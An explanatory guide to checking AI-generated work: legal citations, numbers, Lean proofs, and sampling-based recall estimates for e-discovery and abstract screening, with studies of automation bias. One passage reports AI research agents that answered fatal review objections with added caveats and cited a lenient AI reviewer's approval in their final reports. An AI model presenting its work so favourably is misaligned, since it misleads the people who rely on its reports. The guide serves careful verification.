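Programs that check scientific references also have to trade missed errors against false alarms. In the test by Badalova and Mayr, HalluCiteChecker wrongly flagged the fewest sound references of the five programs, 20 of 71, but it missed 15 of the 33 faulty ones. Hallucinator caught 29 of the faulty references but wrongly flagged 28 sound ones. HalRef flagged 73% of the faulty references and 75% of the sound ones, so its flags did not help tell them apart. It is designed for papers in one conference's format, which may partly explain the result. All five programs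 compare a reference with bibliographic records, so a reviewer could use even a program that made no errors to answer only question 1.

### How often AI tools get citations wrong

The best-known error rate for legal research products comes from Stanford, where Magesh and colleagues found errors in 17% to 33% of queries to products that search a legal database before they answer. The ABA cited this range in July 2024, and UNC Law Library and Demir still cited it in 2026. The finding is now old, and vendors have changed the products since. It is good evidence that connecting a model to a legal database did not eliminate errors, but it doesn't show how often current products make them.

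In a newer study of general chatbots, Liu and colleagues gave 92 drafting prompts to eight versions of ChatGPT and checked more than 8,000 case citations. About 25% were fabricated in the earlier GPT-3.5 versions and 1.23% in the best GPT-4o version of mid-2024, but the rate rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1 in late 2025. At that rate, a brief with 60 citations would contain about four fabrications. The researchers counted as fabricated only cases that did not exist or whose name and citation did not match, so the full error rates were higher. Because these rates are per citation rather than per query, they can't be compared with those for the products Magesh tested.

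Demir tested what models do when the right source is not available. He took 5,314 passages from court opinions, removed the description of a cited case's holding from each, and asked models to pick the missing holding from a list. In 1,670 of them, he replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case and made "none of these" the right answer. Six text-generating models still picked a wrong holding in 38% to 86% of those items. Most were small, cheap models, and all ran at their lowest reasoning settings, so stronger ones might do better. But a lawyer who asks for a case supporting her argument when none exists gives the tool the same problem.

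### Why a second model is not an independent check

A second check is most useful if it tends to fail on different items from the first. Two AI models often fail on the same items, so one may miss the other's mistakes. The lawyer in *Flycatcher* put his brief through three rounds of AI review and still filed invented cases.

Two AI models have usually been trained on much of the same text, so they share its gaps and mistakes. They may also search the same databases. A false reference in a preprint, like the one Ansari traced, can mislead both. Developers also tend to train and grade models in ways that reward guessing over expressing uncertainty, so both models may give a wrong source rather than none. In one of Demir's passages without a correct holding, all six models chose the same wrong holding.

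Demir also measured how much a second model helps. Gemini 3.8 Flash alone cited a wrong holding on 18.4% of items. He then accepted its answer only when pplx-decider, a model that gives a probability for each option instead of writing text, chose the same one. Wrong citations fell to 9.4%. Pplx-decider alone got about 27% of items wrong. If the two models had erred independently, they would have agreed on a wrong answer in at most 5% of items (0.184 × 0.27), about half the actual rate.

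Halving the errors is still worth about 1% more computing, but it also made more work for people, because the share of items sent for review even though the right holding was on the list rose from 3% to 12.7%. A lawyer can sensibly use disagreement between models to decide which citations to read first, but agreement is a poor reason to leave one unread.

A second model is more useful if it has to point to evidence. The lawyer can give the model the full *Oakes* decision and ask it to copy out the sentences that support the claim, instead of asking whether the decision supports it. She can then find those sentences in the decision and read what comes before and after them.

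### Checking numbers and analyses

A scientist who receives a number from an AI tool should trace it to the table it came from. Suppose a tool reports that a drug lowered blood pressure by 12 points. The scientist should open the table in the original paper and confirm the row, column, unit and sign. She should also read the heading, because the 12 may describe only the patients who finished the trial, not everyone who started it. She shouldn't rely on the tool's own copy of the table, since a mistake in the reported number may also appear there.

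To check an AI-generated analysis, a reviewer should rerun the code on the raw data and count the records after each step. If 1,200 patients go in and only 1,060 reach the final calculation, someone has to explain the missing 140. Rerunning the code on a file the AI tool has already cleaned would reproduce the result exactly and hide the loss.

Code that gives the same answer when rerun may be wrong both times, so the reviewer can also test it on a case whose answer she knows. For example, she can simulate patients whose blood pressure falls by exactly five points and check whether the analysis finds a fall of about five. She can also randomly shuffle the "treated" and "untreated" labels among the real patients, which should make the drug's effect disappear. At the usual 5% threshold, about one shuffle in 20 will still show an effect by chance, so she should repeat the test many times and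 worry only if effects appear much more often than that.

### Checking a mathematical proof

Mathematicians can leave part of the work to a proof checker such as Lean, a programming language for writing a theorem and its proof in exact form. The computer then confirms that every step follows from the ones before it. This is a much stronger check than a second model's review, because the program applies fixed logical rules.

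But Lean confirms only that a proof establishes the formal statement, which may differ from the intended theorem. Goldbach's conjecture states that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two prime numbers. Suppose the person writing it in Lean accidentally adds the condition that the even number must be prime. No even number greater than 2 is prime, so the statement is true because it applies to no numbers, and Lean will accept a very short proof. That proof is valid, but it doesn't prove Goldbach's conjecture. Someone who knows the mathematics has to read the formal statement and the definitions it uses to confirm that it is the intended theorem.

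On 6 October 2026, OpenAI created a great deal of work for reviewers by releasing 722 mathematical manuscripts produced by an unreleased model. They cover 372 groups of related results, and about 42% of the main results came with a Lean proof, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three manuscripts for errors within a day. The cause was a wrong sign in one proof. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts.

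Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of OpenAI's AI-generated mathematical results to be correct or fixable. He worries most about the more than half that have no Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Experts have to read those in full, and some of the writing makes that difficult. Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague could not understand the manuscript on one of his favourite problems. OpenAI had acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that the correctness of specialised proofs "is hard to establish without expert review".

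Even a Lean proof may not settle whether the accompanying paper is right. In September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, with a paper and a Lean proof. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the two do not match, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If so, Lean has checked only the proof in the code, and a mathematician who wants to build on the paper's method still has to check it by hand.

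The translation into Lean is another reason for a person to read the statement. According to a company statement quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the same model found the arguments and wrote the Lean versions for ten results OpenAI announced earlier. Lean would reject a false step whoever wrote it, but if the model had misunderstood the problem, it could have made the same mistake in both the argument and the formal statement.

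### When the reviewer has to know the question

Open-ended research has no proof checker, and its results can pass every check described so far and still be worthless. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave the research question from each of two unpublished AI papers to an AI agent running Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power for experiments. Researchers who wrote the original papers, and so were best placed to judge, then graded what the agents wrote as if it were a conference submission.

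The reviewers rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had reviewed the literature, run hundreds of experiments and supplied code that reproduced every result. The problem was the conclusions they drew from those results. One agent tried a few signals from inside a model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could. Viet Nguyen, who co-wrote the original paper, called this "a huge leap". Both agents also tested their ideas on small datasets they had hand-picked or generated.

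Both agents had to submit their drafts to another AI model for review. It never recommended acceptance and raised many of the experts' objections, but it listed the fatal ones among numerous minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing their approach. A separate AI reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited that verdict in their final reports. Since both papers deserved rejection, the study cannot show whether the stricter reviewer would accept good work.

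The sample was only two papers. The graders knew that an AI had written them and had their own preferred approach to each question. A different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in similar ways in a run on one of the questions. Newer models may do better, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test some. Reviewing such a paper will still be difficult in practice, because it took days of work even for people who had spent months on the same question.

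### What the work costs

Checking 60 citations at ten minutes each takes ten hours. At $575 an hour, the rate the court accepted in *Flycatcher*, that costs $5,750, nearly twice the median of $3,000 that Vaquill found in American cases where lawyers had to pay. Fines alone might not justify that expense, but a lawyer who skips the check also risks losing her client's case or her licence, and harming a client who never learns about the error.

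Software can help a reviewer find each source faster, but the reviewer still has to do most of the reading. Even if it confirmed every case and quotation and saved two minutes per citation, the job would still take eight hours. The longest brief Liu and colleagues collected had more than 1,000 citations. Checking them at ten minutes each would take one person over four weeks of full-time work.

The easiest way to save time is to cite less. Liu and colleagues found that newer models put more citations in each document and draw on less familiar cases, which take longer to check. Many of those citations may add nothing to the argument. Cutting 20 of the 60 would save three hours and 20 minutes without checking the rest less carefully.

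### What a checking record should contain

A reviewer should write down each check as she makes it. In the Delaware case, a record with a name and a time beside each citation would have shown the partner before filing whether anyone had looked it up. A column of ticks is not enough, because someone can fill it in without reading anything. The entry for *Oakes* might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
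|---|---|
| Output checked | Draft 3 of the brief, paragraph 12; name and version of the AI tool, date and prompt |
| Claim | A tenant may withhold rent until the landlord repairs the heating |
| 1. Exists? | Yes; opened in Westlaw, and the name and citation match |
| 2. Quotation exact? | No quotation used |
| 3. Supports the claim? | No; page 6 summarises the tenant's argument and page 9 rejects it |
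| 4. Still good law? | Not checked, because the case failed question 3 |
| 5. Contrary sources? | *Oakes* itself is contrary; searched for "withhold rent" and "repair" in this state's appeal decisions and found no case for the tenant |
| Action | Removed the claim as well as the citation |
| Reviewer | Name, date, start and finish times |

The page numbers let a second person repeat the check in a minute or two, and the search terms show how hard the reviewer looked for contrary cases. Reviewers should be allowed to enter "Not checked" so that they have no incentive to guess.

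For a data analysis, the record should identify the raw data file and the version of the code, give the number of data records after each step, and include the results of any test with a known answer. For a Lean proof, the record should contain the formal statement, the version of Lean that accepted the proof, and the name of the mathematician who compared the statement with the intended theorem.

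## How to check thousands of outputs by sampling

A reviewer can keep a checking record for each of 60 citations, but not for each of 100,000 emails. Two common tasks involve too many items for that. In litigation, each side has to search its files and hand over the documents the other side is entitled to see, which lawyers call disclosure or discovery. In a systematic review, researchers read thousands of abstracts to decide which studies to examine in full. In both tasks, an AI tool can sort the items into relevant and irrelevant, but someone still has to find out how many relevant ones it discarded.

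### Which outputs people should read

Reading everything takes a lot of time, and reviewers can still miss relevant material. In June 2026 the law firm Redgrave published a comparison of two ways to review about 45,000 documents from a public archive on the opioid industry. In *Results Are In*, his account of the study, Keeling reports that 24 people using an older sorting tool needed 1,123 hours, while a generative AI tool needed 18 hours of a lawyer's time. The 24 reviewers still missed more than a third of the documents that an expert considered relevant.

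People check a random sample of the outputs and use it to estimate the error rate for the rest. This takes far less time than checking every output, but it corrects only the errors in the sample. If the estimated error rate is too high, someone has to improve the tool and sort the documents again.

A third option is to have the tool rate its confidence in each output and send only the low-confidence ones to people. This works well if most errors have low ratings, but it misses errors with high ratings. John and colleagues also had their three chatbots rate their confidence in each of the 60 contract-law answers from 1 to 10. Meta AI had 19 wrong answers rated 9 or 10, Perplexity had nine and ChatGPT had four. A lawyer who read only the answers rated 8 or lower would have missed all 32 errors. The prompt may have encouraged high ratings, and sorting documents is a different task, but the same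 thing could easily happen there. If executives refer to a secret price agreement as "the fishing trip", a tool that hasn't been given the code may label their emails irrelevant with high confidence.

Reading more of the low-confidence outputs would not reveal this problem. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) prove in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* that checking only the items a tool has selected cannot put any useful limit on what it missed. Two collections could have identical selected piles even if everything the tool discarded was irrelevant in one and relevant in the other. A reviewer who reads only the selected pile would see the same documents in both cases. The same argument applies to high-confidence outputs that nobody reads, so a team that uses confidence ratings also needs a random sample of the unread outputs.

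### Estimating recall from two samples

Suppose an AI tool sorts 100,000 documents for a lawsuit. It marks 20,000 as relevant and discards the other 80,000. A lawyer then reads a random sample from each pile.

| Pile | Documents | Sample | Relevant in the sample | Estimated relevant in the pile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked relevant | 20,000 | 1,000 | 800 (80%) | 16,000 |
| Discarded | 80,000 | 1,500 | 30 (2%) | 1,600 |
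| Total | 100,000 | 2,500 | | 17,600 |

The tool's precision is about 80% and its elusion about 2%. Recall is the share of all relevant documents that it found:

recall = 16,000 / (16,000 + 1,600) ≈ 91%

The elusion estimate depends on only 30 documents, so another random sample could easily have given a different figure. The exact binomial 95% confidence interval for elusion is about 1.35% to 2.84%. That means the tool missed between 1,080 and 2,270 relevant documents, and its recall is between 87.6% and 93.7%.

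This interval treats the 16,000 as exact, although it also comes from a sample. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari allow for both uncertainties by combining the lowest plausible number of documents found with the highest plausible number missed, each with a 2.5% chance of being wrong. Here the limits are about 15,480 and 2,270, so the lawyer can be 95% confident that recall is at least 87.2%. Since the uncertainty in precision hardly changes the result, any extra time is better spent on the discarded pile. Reading 6,000 discarded documents instead of 1,500 would roughly halve the width of the interval.

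The lawyer also has to finalise the tool's settings before she draws the samples. If she studies the 30 missed documents, rewrites the prompt to catch them and sorts everything again, she needs a fresh sample to measure the new result, because the tool would do unusually well on those 30.

She would have learned much less from confidence ratings. Suppose she had sent reviewers only the 5,000 decisions with the lowest ratings, and these included 400 of the 1,600 missed documents. Perfect reviewers would have raised recall to 93%, but nobody would have known about the other 1,200 missed documents.

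### Why low elusion can hide poor recall

Elusion is a share of the discarded pile, which can be much larger than the number of relevant documents. Suppose that in a second lawsuit the tool marks only 2,000 of 100,000 documents as relevant, with the same 80% precision and 2% elusion as before. It has found 1,600 relevant documents and missed 1,960, so its recall is only 45%. If 2% of a collection is relevant, a tool that discards every document also has an elusion of 2%, but its recall is zero.

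In the Redgrave study, an expert read a random sample of 1,000 documents without knowing how either method had classified them, and found 73 relevant. The 24-person review had missed 26 of those 73, so its recall was 64%. Its elusion was still only 3%, because it had discarded about 880 of the 1,000 documents.

The older tool's own check was even more misleading. That review used active learning, in which the tool chose which documents people should read next and learned from their decisions. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* explains that the final check sampled only documents no one had read. It found no relevant ones and reported 100% recall, but it could not detect relevant documents that people had read and wrongly rejected. An elusion sample should therefore cover everything the team does not plan to hand over, whether a person or the tool rejected it.

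Relevant documents can also be left out before the AI tool reviews anything. If the lawyer used search terms to select the 100,000 documents, and those terms matched 80% of the relevant ones in the company's files, recall for the whole process is 0.80 × 0.91, or about 73%.

### When a sample contains no errors

A sample with no errors does not show that the full set has none. If a share *p* of the items are errors, the chance that *n* random items include none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest error rate that would still produce an error-free sample at least 5% of the time is approximately 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. If reviewers check 300 random items and find no errors, the error rate could still be nearly 1%.

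If the lawyer had found no relevant documents in a sample of 300 from the discarded pile, about 800 of the 80,000 could still be relevant. In the first lawsuit that would be acceptable, because recall would be at least 95%. In the second, where the tool found only 1,600 relevant documents and discarded 98,000, recall could be as low as 62%.

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari calculate that if a reviewer samples 300 items from a discarded pile of 70,000 and finds no relevant ones, the pile contains at most 853 relevant items, with 97.5% confidence. Finding one relevant item raises that limit to 1,287, and finding two raises it to 1,668. This gives a reviewer a reason to stop early, before finding any, so the team should decide the sample size beforehand.

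The rule also helps a team plan its sample size. To show that elusion is no more than 0.1%, the team needs to sample about 3,000 documents and find no relevant ones.

### When the reviewers are wrong

These calculations assume that the people reading the samples make no mistakes. Suppose they miss 30% of the relevant documents in the sample from the discarded pile but none in the other sample. The 30 they found are then only 70% of the true number, which is about 43. The discarded pile therefore contains about 1,600/0.7, or 2,286, relevant documents, and recall is 87.5% rather than 91%.

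The same correction applies to the interval. Dividing the upper limit for elusion, 2.84%, by 0.7 gives about 4.1%, which lowers the bottom of the recall range from 87.6% to about 83%. The lawyer needs some evidence for the 70%, such as from seeded errors.

If reviewers missed the same share of relevant documents in both samples, their mistakes would not change the estimate of recall. But they will often miss a larger share in the discarded sample, where relevant documents are rare. ACEDS also warns of bias when reviewers know that the tool has already rejected every document they are reading. The lawyer can reduce this bias by shuffling the two samples together and hiding the tool's decisions.

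A miss rate of 30% is realistic. Cormack and Grossman (2026) re-analysed the Redgrave data in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* and found that the contract reviewers had rejected 34% of the documents the expert judged relevant. The expert rejected 61% of the documents the reviewers had accepted. In earlier studies, pairs of professional reviewers agreed on only 16% to 35% of the documents that at least one of them had marked relevant. When one expert judged the same documents twice, the two sets of judgments agreed on 60% to 81% by the same measure.

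Redgrave's expert also changed his mind. The researchers showed him the AI tool's reasons for marking 151 documents relevant that he had marked irrelevant, and he changed ten of them to relevant. In *Gen AI TAR*, Cameron calculates that the expert's first reading had therefore missed at least 10 of 83 relevant documents, or 12%. But no second expert checked those ten, Cameron points out, so the expert may have corrected real mistakes or merely been persuaded by the tool's reasons.

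### Estimating what two reviewers both missed

The lawyer can estimate how much her reviewers miss by having two of them read the same documents separately. Suppose she gives Ana and Ben a fresh sample of 1,500 discarded documents. Ana finds 40 relevant ones and Ben finds 36, with 30 appearing on both lists. Together they find 46 different documents.

Ben found 30 of Ana's 40, which suggests that he finds 75% of the relevant documents. If his 36 are 75% of the total, the total is 48:

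estimated total = 40 × 36 / 30 = 48

So about two relevant documents were missed by both of them. Elusion in this sample is 48/1,500, or 3.2%, and estimated recall falls to about 86%.

This calculation assumes that Ben is just as likely to find a document that Ana missed as one she found. In practice, both will probably notice an email with the subject "Price agreement", and both may overlook a handwritten note in a bad scan. Suppose the sample also contains 12 relevant documents in Polish, a language neither of them reads. The true total is then 60, but their lists don't change, so the calculation still gives 48. Shared blind spots make the estimate too low. Choosing reviewers with different languages or backgrounds would help, but the lawyer can't be sure that this removes every shared blind spot.

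Documents marked relevant by mistake raise the estimate. If eight of the ten documents that only Ana marked are actually irrelevant, the estimate falls to 32 × 36 / 30, or about 38. Before using the formula, the lawyer should have someone recheck at least the 16 documents that only one reviewer marked.

### How well generative AI sorts documents

According to Redgrave's study, the generative AI tool, Relativity's aiR for Review, found 88% of the relevant documents and the 24-person review found 64%. Cormack and Grossman argue that this comparison is unfair. In the older process, a document counted as found only if both the tool and a contract reviewer accepted it, whereas the AI tool's selections counted without any human approval. They recalculated recall for both tools under each rule:

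| Who decides | Active learning | Generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| The tool alone | 97% | 88% |
| The tool, then the contract reviewers | 64% | 60% |

The 97% is less impressive than it looks, because the active-learning tool selected more than three-quarters of the collection. Handing over that many documents would rarely be sensible.

More importantly, comparing the rows shows that requiring a contract reviewer to approve the AI tool's selections would have lowered its recall from 88% to 60%, judged by the expert's decisions. The reviewers rejected many relevant documents, which are false alarms in the residual-error formula. They would also have removed some irrelevant documents, which matters because only 29% of the tool's selections were relevant. But a lawyer who added this step to make the process safer would have withheld many documents that the other side was entitled to see.

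Cormack and Grossman also trained an older kind of program on 2,000 of the contract reviewers' decisions, and it roughly matched the AI tool. They developed this method, so they have an interest in the result. Keeling published his account on the website of Relativity, which sells the AI tool.

The study is too small to settle which method is better. The expert's sample contained only 73 relevant documents, so the 95% interval for recall runs from 78% to 94% for the AI tool and from 52% to 75% for the 24-person review. The study also covers only one set of documents, from litigation so widely reported that the model may have learned about it in training. Redgrave has not published its prompts, so nobody else can repeat the test exactly.

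### What courts accept

American courts have not set a minimum recall for every case. Lawyers commonly aim for about 70% to 80%, and ACEDS describes an estimate of 76% as "arguably respectable". Courts have paid more attention to how the parties calculate recall and whether a better search would justify its cost.

In *In re Broiler Chicken*, an antitrust case, a 2018 order required three samples: 500 documents that reviewers had accepted, 500 that they had rejected and 2,000 that nobody had read. An ACEDS article uses a hypothetical collection of five million documents to show why the second sample matters. Estimated recall is 76% if the lawyers sample only the unread documents, but 37% if they also count the relevant documents that reviewers wrongly rejected. The arithmetic is sound, although the article's author has advised plaintiffs, who benefit from stricter checks.

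Magistrate Judge Singh ordered the same method in *In re Insulin Pricing* in April 2025. The defendant, Express Scripts, had wanted to exclude from its sample any documents that went through quality control. Singh worried that this would produce "opaque and potentially unreliable recall calculations". eDiscovery Today's *Informal Discovery Dispute* (2025) reports that Singh also declined to set a stopping point in advance, preferring to decide it as the review proceeded.

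In January 2026, Winston & Strawn's *Guardrails Before Greenlights* (2026) reported that courts had not yet decided whether generative AI may make the final decision on relevance. On 30 June, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler addressed such a workflow in *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, an antitrust case in California. According to DLA Piper (2026), LinkedIn had used search terms to narrow its files, let aiR for Review make the final decisions, and had people check samples from each category. The plaintiffs wanted LinkedIn to run the tool on all the files and to disclose its elusion estimates and the number of human reviewers, but they did not object to the tool itself.

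Beeler refused both requests. Arnold & Porter's *Court Declines to Give Generative AI Review Special Scrutiny* (2026) explains that she applied the disclosure duty the parties had already agreed to for older sorting software. The order does not bind other courts, and ComplexDiscovery's *Federal Magistrate Judge Treats LinkedIn's Relativity aiR Workflow as TAR* describes it as closely tied to the facts of the case. The order also gives little guidance on what recall is adequate, since LinkedIn did not have to disclose the elusion estimates.

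Two days later, another California order reached the opposite result. In *FTC v. Uber*, the court ordered Uber to hand over a sample of the irrelevant documents used to train an older tool, according to DISCO, a company that sells review software. The parties had no agreement on transparency, and the agency had specifically challenged the tool's results. A party that wants to see the other side's error rates should therefore negotiate for them before the review begins.

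The parties in *James v. Cerebras* did so. eDiscovery Today's *Comprehensive ESI Protocol Includes Hyperlinked Files, Generative AI and More* (2026) reports that their agreed order of 7 July requires sampling of the discarded pile at 95% confidence and caps elusion at 3%. That cap alone would be a weak safeguard, since the Redgrave review missed more than a third of the relevant documents with an elusion of about 3%. On her podcast, Twigger describes what appears to be the same agreement and says it also requires the parties to report recall and precision, with a margin of error of two percentage points. That margin is wide when the figure being estimated is small. In the worked example, elusion of 2% give or take two points would mean that the tool missed between none and 3,200 relevant documents, for a recall between 83% and 100%.

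### When to stop screening abstracts

A systematic reviewer usually has far fewer relevant items to find than a lawyer, and missing one trial could change the conclusion. Cochrane's joint position on AI sets no minimum recall, but researchers who test screening tools often use 95% as a benchmark. They commonly measure how much reading a tool saves by the time screeners have found 95% of the relevant records.

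During a real review, nobody knows how many relevant studies there are, so screeners need a rule for when to stop. One shortcut is to stop after a run of irrelevant abstracts, such as 50 in a row, but this is poor evidence that few relevant studies remain. Even if 50 abstracts chosen at random were all irrelevant, nearly 6% of the rest could still be relevant, and the next 50 in a ranked list are not a random sample.

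A sounder rule is to sample the unread abstracts at random and stop only when the result would be very unlikely if recall were below the target. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari credit a 2020 paper by Callaghan and Müller-Hansen with a rule of this kind. Suppose a screener has found 100 relevant studies and has 5,000 unread abstracts. To claim 95% recall, she has to rule out that six or more relevant studies remain. She therefore has to read a random sample of nearly 2,000 unread abstracts and find no relevant studies. If six remained, a sample of that size would have a 5% chance of missing them all.

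This requires a lot of reading, and without further assumptions, no method of choosing abstracts can avoid most of it. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that the number of items a reviewer must read grows in proportion to the size of the discarded pile divided by the number of misses she wants to rule out. A team that cannot read that many can still publish its review, but it should report the recall that its sample supports.

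### How well language models screen abstracts

Some recent results are very good. *TiAb Review Plugin* (2026) tested Gemini 3.0 Flash Preview on 16,645 records from five sets of studies on sepsis, which people had already labelled. With a prompt to include a study when in doubt, the model had a recall of 94% to 100% and missed four relevant records in total. It excluded 49% to 88% of the records in each set, which would have left people far fewer to read.

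These figures show again that elusion is a poor guide to recall when relevant items are rare. The model excluded at least 8,000 records, so its elusion was no more than about 0.05%, yet it missed about 6% of the relevant studies in one set. The tool's developers ran the test, and all five sets concerned the same disease, so the tool's recall on another topic could be quite different.

Yamoah, Schroeder and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning A Large Language Model for Systematic Review Screening*, trained a small model on human decisions from one large review. On the full set of 8,277 studies, the model found 91% of the relevant ones and correctly rejected 86% of the others. It gave the same answers every time they ran it. But 91% falls short of the 95% benchmark, and a model trained for one review may not work on another.

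Older tests varied even more. *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-4 screened more than 24,000 abstracts from six clinical reviews. The model made the right decision 91% of the time but found only 76% of the relevant studies. Accuracy is a poor measure here because most abstracts are irrelevant, so a model can score well mainly by rejecting them. Another model, FlanT5, found 94% of the relevant studies but rejected only 32% of the irrelevant ones, which would have left people with most of the reading.

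The wording of the prompt also affected recall, so a research team can't assume a published figure will hold for its own question and settings. Before relying on a model, the team should have two people label a random set of its own abstracts, then run the model on that set with the exact prompt the team plans to use. The set has to contain enough relevant studies to give a useful estimate of recall. If only 1% of the abstracts are relevant, a random set of 1,000 will include about ten, and even a model that finds all ten could miss about a quarter of the relevant studies in the full collection.

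## How many errors reviewers catch and what improves the number

The earlier worked examples assumed that a reviewer catches 60% of errors or misses 30% of the relevant documents. Measured rates vary much more widely. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2026) asked online workers to check figures from company reports. The workers caught 82% of garbled numbers but only 31% of numbers that didn't fit a definition in the instructions. A catch rate applies to one kind of error, reviewer and task, so a law firm or laboratory can't safely use a rate from a published study as its own.

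### Why attentive people miss errors

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer with less checking than the evidence warrants. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick demonstrated it in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), in which students flew a simulated aircraft and watched its gauges, which were reliable. Half of them also had a computer that usually alerted them when a gauge needed attention. When the computer failed to give an alert, the students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it on the same events. The students with the computer had stopped reading the gauges carefully.

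Wrong advice can also mislead people on easy tasks. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023), participants sorted images by their proportions of dark and light cells, and an AI system gave wrong advice about one mixture. People with this advice made more mistakes on that mixture than people without it, but almost none on the other images, so the task's difficulty does not explain the errors.

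Loss of vigilance is a decline in attention over time, and it happens even without machine advice. Norman Mackworth measured it in *The breakdown of vigilance during prolonged visual search* (1948), after the British air force found that radar operators were missing submarines. He had people watch a pointer move round a blank dial in small steps and press a key whenever it made an occasional jump of twice the usual length. They missed about 16% of the jumps in the first half-hour and about 26% in the second.

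People also miss targets more often when the targets are rare, even when they are rested and working without an AI tool. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner tested this with images that resembled X-rays of luggage in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005). People missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in 100 did. Later experiments by Wolfe's group suggest that people are just as able to see rare targets as common ones but become more willing to decide that nothing is there. As a result, they also raise fewer false alarms.

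A lawyer who checks citations from a tool that is wrong 1% of the time could experience all three effects. Errors are rare from the start, her attention may fade during the afternoon, and the tool's good record gives her a reason to trust it. A break might restore her attention, but errors would still be rare and she would still have a reason to trust the tool.

These experiments used dials and pictures, so we can't use them to estimate how many errors a lawyer would miss. But they are a reason to distrust tests in which half the outputs are wrong, because a reviewer who does well on such a test may catch a smaller share of the errors in ordinary work, where they are rare.

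### Checking figures from company reports

Beck and colleagues showed 2,784 people in the United States ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions. Each table came with a figure that an AI system had supposedly extracted, and the worker had to accept or reject it. The researchers had in fact chosen the figures and planted the errors, so they knew every correct answer. They randomly varied three features of the task:

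- whether the first three figures were all right or all wrong
- whether a worker who rejected a figure had to type in the correct one
- whether the most accurate 10% of workers would receive a bonus of £0.75.

They then measured performance on the last seven tables, four of which had a wrong figure. Workers judged about two-thirds of these figures correctly. Seeing three errors in a row at the start did not make them noticeably better at catching later ones, so an early bad experience with a tool may not make people check it more carefully.

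The type of error mattered much more. Workers caught about 77% of figures that came from the wrong year or the wrong category of emissions, nearly the same share as for garbled numbers. They could find these errors by comparing the figure with the table, but the errors they usually missed required understanding which emissions the rules counted. The same lack of knowledge caused false alarms. Only 21% of workers correctly judged one accurate figure, which they could verify only if they knew a particular accounting distinction.

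About 1,230 of the workers had answered questions about their attitudes to AI a week earlier. Those who were sceptical caught more errors and were more accurate overall, but they raised more false alarms. The researchers did not assign these attitudes at random, so people who distrust AI may differ in other ways that make them better checkers. Scepticism was especially useful in this experiment because most of the seven figures were wrong. If only one figure in 100 were wrong, the extra false alarms could outweigh the extra catches.

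The workers spent an average of 55 seconds on a table whether they judged it correctly or not, so a supervisor could not have used time logs alone to tell which judgments were correct.

### Correcting a mark that is plainly wrong

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (2026), Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos tested reviewers who knew the work well by asking 1,339 Greek teachers to review a mark of 5 out of 10 on a student's exercise. Some teachers saw an exercise with four right answers out of five, which deserved 8, and others saw one with a single right answer, which deserved 2. About half read that a colleague had given the mark, and the rest read that an AI system had. All saw a list of which answers were right, so they could work out the fair mark by counting.

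When the mark was too harsh, teachers who thought it came from a colleague ended up an average of 1.39 points from the fair mark, compared with 1.59 points for those who thought it came from an AI system. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, the researchers estimated that the AI label increased the average distance from the fair mark by 0.30 points, or 22%. When the mark was too generous, the label made no clear difference.

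A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would have been three points from the fair mark. On average, the teachers removed only about half of the error in the harsh mark and less than 40% of the error in the generous one. Most of the remaining error would have been there even if they had believed a colleague had given the mark, so replacing the AI tool with a human first marker would have helped only a little.

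Goulas and colleagues think that teachers take strictness as a sign of competence in an AI system. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the effect, because the teachers rated the marker's ability only after giving their own mark. On average, they also rated the AI below the colleague in both situations. The AI label had a clear effect on teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree or felt confident with technology, but no clear effect on older or less confident teachers. Some of these differences could be due to chance.

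Each teacher reviewed only one exercise, and no real student's mark was at stake. The experiment also can't show whether a benefits official would treat a wrong recommendation to refuse a claim the way the teachers treated a harsh mark.

### Judges who see risk scores

Judges in American criminal courts have used risk scores for years. In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether to release the person without payment or require cash bail. A score called the Public Safety Assessment uses age and criminal history to estimate whether the person will miss a court date or commit a crime, and a formula turns the score into a recommendation. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, showed the judge the recommendation in a random half of real cases and compared the decisions made with and without it.

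| Decision | Recommendation hidden (943 cases) | Recommendation shown (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and recommendation agreed | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Judge released; recommendation was cash bail | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Judge required cash bail; recommendation was release | 9.4% | 7.4% |

The judge moved slightly towards the recommendations but still rejected about a quarter of them, usually to be more lenient.

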